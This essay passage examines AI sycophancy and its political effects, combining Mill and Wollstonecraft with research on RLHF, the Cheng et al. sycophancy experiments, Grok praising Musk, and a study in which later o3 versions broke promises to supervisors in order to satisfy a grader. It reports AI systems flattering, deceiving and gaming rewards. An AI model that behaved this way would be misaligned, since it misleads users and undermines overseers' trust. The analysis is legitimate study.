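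Australia's "robodebt" scheme did something similar with welfare. From 2016 it sent people automated demands to repay benefits, many of them wrong, and the early letters left out the phone number of the team that handled disputes. Many people paid money they did not owe. Others collected their stories online under #NotMyDebt, and a court case led the government to concede in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The people who paid were frightened or worn out, while those who fought did so together and in public, and neither group had anyone to charm. Those who fought could also go to court, which an AI controller's subjects might not be able to do.

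## AI systems that flatter, and AI systems that invite flattery

Unlike the software that dealt with delivery drivers and robodebt claimants, many AI systems are very polite, and they can flatter their users. A chatbot may call a mediocre poem moving, or tell a man who has just insulted his sister that he was right to set a boundary. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than is warranted. A system can therefore flatter the people who depend on it, just as they can flatter the system. It can also flatter whoever controls it, which may spoil a ruler much as Mill thought a wife's submission spoiled her husband.

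### Treated like queens

When a machine flatters its dependants, the roles are the reverse of those when a wife flatters her husband, but Wollstonecraft thought that women also received a great deal of flattery, and that it helped to keep them down. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, she complained that men treated women like queens only to delude them "by hollow respect", until they gave up their rights or never claimed them. She compared such women to caged birds with nothing to do but preen. These women got food and clothes without working, and gave up health, liberty and virtue in exchange.

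Wollstonecraft had small courtesies in mind as well as grand ones. She wrote that she could hardly keep a straight face when a man rushed to pick up a handkerchief or shut a door that the lady could have reached by moving a pace or two. In her experience, the men most scrupulous about this were the most inclined to tyrannise over women and despise them. She did not object to politeness, and wanted men to show women the ordinary civility they showed each other.

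Wollstonecraft's royal example was Louis XIV, who flattered women by "a puerile attention to the whole sex". During his reign they gained a princely distinction that she called fatal to reason and virtue. On her account, he used attention to bind people to his rule, without having to give women any say in it.

This harm does not follow the five steps. A flattered woman is more like Adam Smith's nobleman, who had no need to improve himself, and she may not notice what she lacks. Wollstonecraft wrote that woman had always been "either a slave or a despot", and that both positions held back her reason. She also remarked that authority always keeps kings from "rational converse", as their sex does women. Few people will tell a king that he is talking nonsense, and gallant men will not correct a woman either.

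Suppose a state's AI system refuses a woman's request for a ground-floor flat. It tells her that she has explained her needs more clearly than almost any other applicant and that her patience is admirable. She leaves rather pleased, whereas a curt refusal might have led her to consult a lawyer, or at least to talk to her neighbours. Louis XIV could give his attention to only so many people, but a ruler with such a system could have it give 50 million compliments a day at very little expense.

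That is possible, but it doesn't describe any existing government. Today's chatbots are sycophantic because of how companies train them.

### How approval turns into flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's opinions of its answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and scores each new answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

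This can magnify a very slight taste for flattery. Suppose people pick a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, so a chatbot that flattered people half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterwards.

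People appear to have a taste for flattery from AI systems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces research on sycophancy to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, and to Sharma and colleagues, who studied five AI assistants. Sharma's team also analysed a large set of human choices and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people picked. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. It cites a finding that models became much worse at simple arithmetic when a user had stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

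How fast a habit spreads in training depends on how common it is at the start and how well it scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula, inspired by population genetics, in which each round of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to π × A, where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and A is their average advantage in score. For mild praise that appears in 20% of answers and has an advantage of 0.1, π × A is 0.02. For much cleverer flattery that appears in only 1% of answers and has an advantage of 1, it is 0.01, so the mild praise spreads faster at first.

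Training could make a chatbot more flattering without rewarding flattery itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features inside a model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems, and found that features positively correlated with reward at the start tended to increase, while negatively correlated ones tended to decrease. If a chatbot's most careful answers were also its most flattering, rewarding only care could make it more flattering too.

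In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model far too agreeable. The company later said that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### Surer of themselves and slower to apologise

The best evidence of what sycophancy does to people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first showed that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When the conduct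 described was harmful or dishonest, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. An October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had covered two of them, with 1,604 participants. In two experiments, people imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do, and others used one that disapproved more readily. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

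| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling in the right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who did not. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those with a critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with a sycophantic one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies higher, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

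These are large effects for a single conversation, but the experiments can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person. The effect on willingness to make amends was smallest in the most realistic experiment.

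Participants became surer of themselves and slower to apologise, faults that Mill found in husbands. Nothing in the results suggests that they became cunning or servile. A sycophantic system might therefore give people some of the vices of a petty despot while leaving them entirely dependent, a combination Wollstonecraft would have recognised from her caged queens.

Newer models still flatter users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave users more reasons for what they were already inclined to do than against it, though there was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The ELEPHANT test measures how far models protect a user's self-image. *When the market asks no price* reports that models in this test affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, so a husband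 and wife who each asked the same chatbot about a quarrel could both be told they were right.

Some evidence also links flattery to dependence. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that learners who found AI more sycophantic regulated their own studying less, depended on AI more and had less autonomy. Learners who felt that it challenged them showed the opposite pattern. The study measured sycophancy by reversing the direction of a workplace ingratiation scale, so that it covered a machine's efforts to please a person. These are only associations, and learners who already rely heavily on AI may use it in ways that invite agreement. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a similar finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions.

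### Whether users can leave

The obvious reply is that people who dislike flattery can use another chatbot. Mill called the freedom to choose whom to serve "a most insufficient" alleviation for wives, though the only one for people who were allowed nothing but servitude. Using a chatbot isn't servitude, and a person who can stop using one is in a far better position than any wife Mill described.

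But the freedom to leave reduces flattery only if flattery makes people leave, and Cheng's participants preferred flattery. Suppose two companies offer chatbots that differ only in that one flatters. If users are 13% more likely to return to the flattering one each month, after six months it will have kept about twice as many of its original users as the frank one (1.13⁶ ≈ 2.1). People don't always do what they tell researchers they will, so the real difference may be smaller. Even so, competition could push the frank company towards flattery.

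People punish flattery when they can see how it harms them. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code discovers the problem when she runs it, but a man whose chatbot praised his angry letter to his sister may never learn that the letter is why she stopped calling.

Developers also have reasons to curb flattery, including embarrassment and lawsuits. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The launch also set off the #Keep4o protest, so some users experienced a more restrained model as a loss. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

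If an AI controller had the only system in the country, people could not leave for a competitor, so he would have no commercial reason to flatter them. The system might still flatter them if the controller wanted them contented, or if he had not removed a tendency to flatter that it acquired as a commercial product.

### Trying to please the machine

Flattering a system makes sense only if the system responds to it (b in the inequality). The evidence that courtesy helps is thin and contradictory. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024) found that rude requests often got worse answers, but that excessive politeness brought no reliable benefit. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) put 50 questions to GPT-4o in five tones, and the model answered 84.8% correctly in the rudest tone and 80.8% in the most polite. These studies measured the quality of answers, not whether a system would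 give a better flat to someone who praised it.

Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that forms of persuasion that work on people could also make a model more likely to comply with requests it would usually refuse, so b is probably not zero for present systems. But its size varies from model to model, and what works on one version may fail or backfire on the next.

Sycophantic systems may also respond more to confidence than to charm. SYCON Bench, a benchmark listed in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measures how soon a model abandons its position when a user keeps disagreeing. If a model that gave way easily were in charge of housing, the woman who got two bedrooms would be the one who kept insisting that she was entitled to them. Her neighbours would learn to be pushy rather than charming, which is similar to how Mill's scold got her way.

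People might also use AI to please the controller's AI. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models which judge writing tend to favour text they wrote themselves. If a controller's system had this bias, applicants might have a similar model write their letters. This would be strategic adaptation, and the applicants would not have to admire anything or even read what they had sent.

### Deferring to it

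People who treat an AI system as an authority are not necessarily trying to please it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and academic collaborators, used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that they could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. In about one in 3,900, which would be nearly 400 in the sample, the user treated Claude as an authority to a severe degree. Some called it "Master". Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm.

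Users who called Claude "Master" sounded very like dependants, but Claude could not cut off their incomes, and they had no obvious favour to gain from it. Presumably most of them thought it knew best or enjoyed being told what to do. They were very rare, although even a small share of the conversations on a popular service involves a lot of people.

A milder kind of deference seems to be much more common. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as fair or honest when the chatbots were only echoing them. Labeling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but didn't make them any less susceptible to sycophancy. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that public debate about the coming of very capable AI may prime people to defer before they type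 anything.

Deference can damage judgment even if nobody gains by it, so it resembles passivity more than ingratiation. A person who defers to a sycophantic system ends up deferring to her own first opinion, which she now holds with more confidence because she thinks an expert has checked it.

Some people are polite to AI in case it later turns on them. In a survey by Future, the publisher of TechRadar, about two thirds of American users said they were polite to AI, and 12% gave a possible AI uprising as their reason. Some of them were surely joking. If the rest were serious, their politeness is the pandering that Sparrow predicted, though it takes very little effort. It is also harmless, and Wollstonecraft would not have objected to a habit of civility. She would have had more reason to worry about somebody who stopped criticising AI companies in public in case a future system read the criticism.

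### What obedience does to a ruler

Mill's argument about marriage was as much about the husband's character as the wife's. He called the relation of superiors to dependants "the nursery of these vices of character", meaning violence, sulking and open selfishness. He thought that almost everyone to whom others yield goes on encroaching until somebody resists. In most relationships a man had to suppress the worst side of himself, and in time this became second nature, but at home he did not have to. He added that men learn nothing so easily as "self-worship", and that it was most intense in those who had nobody beneath them except a wife and children.

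Obedient machines may not have the same effect. Mill objected that men learned to treat their own will as law for "another rational being", and a ruler who thinks of his AI system as an appliance does not learn that from the system. Machines may also be poor at supplying one of the pleasures of power. In a passage that Wollstonecraft borrowed from Adam Smith, a historian of Louis XIV says that the embarrassment of people who spoke to the king "flattered that secret satisfaction with which he felt his own superiority". A system could imitate embarrassment, but it might flatter the ruler less because he would know that he had paid for the imitation.

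The part of Mill's explanation that concerns resistance carries over better. A ruler who spends his days with systems that never object gets no practice in restraining himself, whatever he believes about their inner lives. Human servants offer some resistance, because they get tired, show displeasure and want to go home. The system's obedience also affects people. If the ruler tells it to stop a town's payments and it does, his will has become law for 40,000 rational beings without his having to watch one official hesitate.

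He might also believe a machine's praise more readily than a courtier's. He knows the courtier wants a governorship, but the machine has no visible motive, so its praise can seem impartial. Cheng's results on perceived objectivity suggest that this would make the praise more effective, although none of the participants was a ruler.

The best-known case of a chatbot praising its owner involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025, The Guardian and other outlets reported that Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and had one of the ten best minds in history. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me", and added a crude insult about himself.

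His explanation is plausible for the silliest examples, because users were competing to produce them. It is less convincing for simple questions about who was fitter or cleverer, which got similar answers. But the reports contained no proof that anyone at xAI had asked for the praise. An episode four months earlier suggests how a model might come to favour its owner without instructions. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match it. Prendergast's analyst similarly went to lunch to find out which opinion to agree with.

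### Whose approval counts

Training can make an AI system pursue approval, though not necessarily its owner's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of a training run that was meant to make it more capable and included no safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims at good work behaves the same as one that aims at a good score, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

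The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

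| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted the task finished | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, even against the company's leaders. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against leaders and left the grader out, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

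These results may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The public also did not use the versions of o3 without safety training.

If a controller's system did resemble the later version of o3, it would flatter a ruler whose ratings were its score. But if its score were the number of petitions it closed in an hour, it would close petitions, and the ruler's vanity would have no effect on it. If the score were the subjects' approval, it would flatter them instead, as chatbots now flatter their users. A vain ruler who left the scoring to his engineers might end up with a system that aimed for high scores from their software instead of flattering him.

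*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general account of why such habits spread. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. A model that practises only sonnets can learn what makes a good sonnet, and working out what the grader wants adds little. If it practises 10,000 different tasks equally often, a trick that suits only one of them is rewarded at most once in 10,000 attempts, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn a reward every time. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training lets reasoning about reward take over even if it was very rare at the start.

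Something similar may have happened at courts. An engineer who spent his life on canals could rise by understanding them. But when the king moved a minister from canals to the navy and then to church affairs, knowing what the king wanted to hear was the only skill the minister could use in every post.

### An adviser trained for candour

A ruler who wanted honest advice could have an AI system trained to give it. He might do better than Tiberius, who kept being flattered though he disliked it, because an AI adviser need not have rivals for a governorship or a family that would suffer if the ruler took offence.

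Some research suggests that this kind of training can work. OpenAI reports that its models improved substantially on measures of traits such as truthfulness between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In a related experiment, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing such traits in realistic situations in fields including health and education. The model then did better on over 80% of more than 50 evaluations that the training had not covered. The beneficial examples made up only a small fraction of the training data, so a developer might not have to give up much to include them.

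A ruler may struggle to know what kind of adviser he has. When the documents stated that the grader wanted honesty, the later version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time, apparently because honesty would score well. A ruler who sincerely rewarded candour would get frank advice both from an honest system and from one that was candid only to score well. But if he asked for candour and gave low marks to every briefing that criticised his war, the honest system would keep criticising the war, at least for a while, while the other would start praising it.

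He could have an independent office score the adviser's forecasts. If the office compares a harvest forecast with the actual harvest, his mood has no effect on the score. This works for harvests, but no later measurement will settle whether his speech was moving or his cause was just, and a vain man is more likely to want reassurance about those.

Even an honest AI adviser might not stay honest. A human minister who thinks a war is a mistake will probably still think so after the king shouts at him, and people will notice if the king dismisses him. A controller can retrain an AI adviser overnight without outsiders knowing. Mill held that "the only school of genuine moral sentiment is society between equals", and an adviser whose opinions the controller can rewrite is not his equal, however frank it is today. The adviser would be a better check on the controller if a parliament or court had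 to approve every change to it. He would then regularly hear advice from a system he could neither frighten nor alter on his own, which is more resistance than the husbands Mill described met at home.
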